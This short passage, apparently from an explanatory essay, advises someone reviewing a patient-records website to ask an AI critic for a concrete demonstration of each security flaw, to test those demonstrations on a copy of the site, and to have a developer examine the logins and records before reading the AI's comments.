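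An AI critic is more useful if she asks it for a way to demonstrate each flaw, such as an address to open or a wrong password to try. She can try these on a copy of the site with invented patients. If the demonstration works, she doesn't have to trust the critic. If it fails, or if the critic offers none, the flaw may still be real, and she can put it on a list for a developer. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study needed about 50 minutes for each short program, so having a developer examine a few serious warnings should cost much less than a review of the whole site.

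But a developer who sees only that list will probably concentrate on what the AI flagged. The teachers in the EduPanel study rated each video before they saw the AI's scores, and the same order would make sense here. The developer could spend the first hour on the logins and the patients' records, where a missed flaw would do the most harm, and then read the AI's comments.
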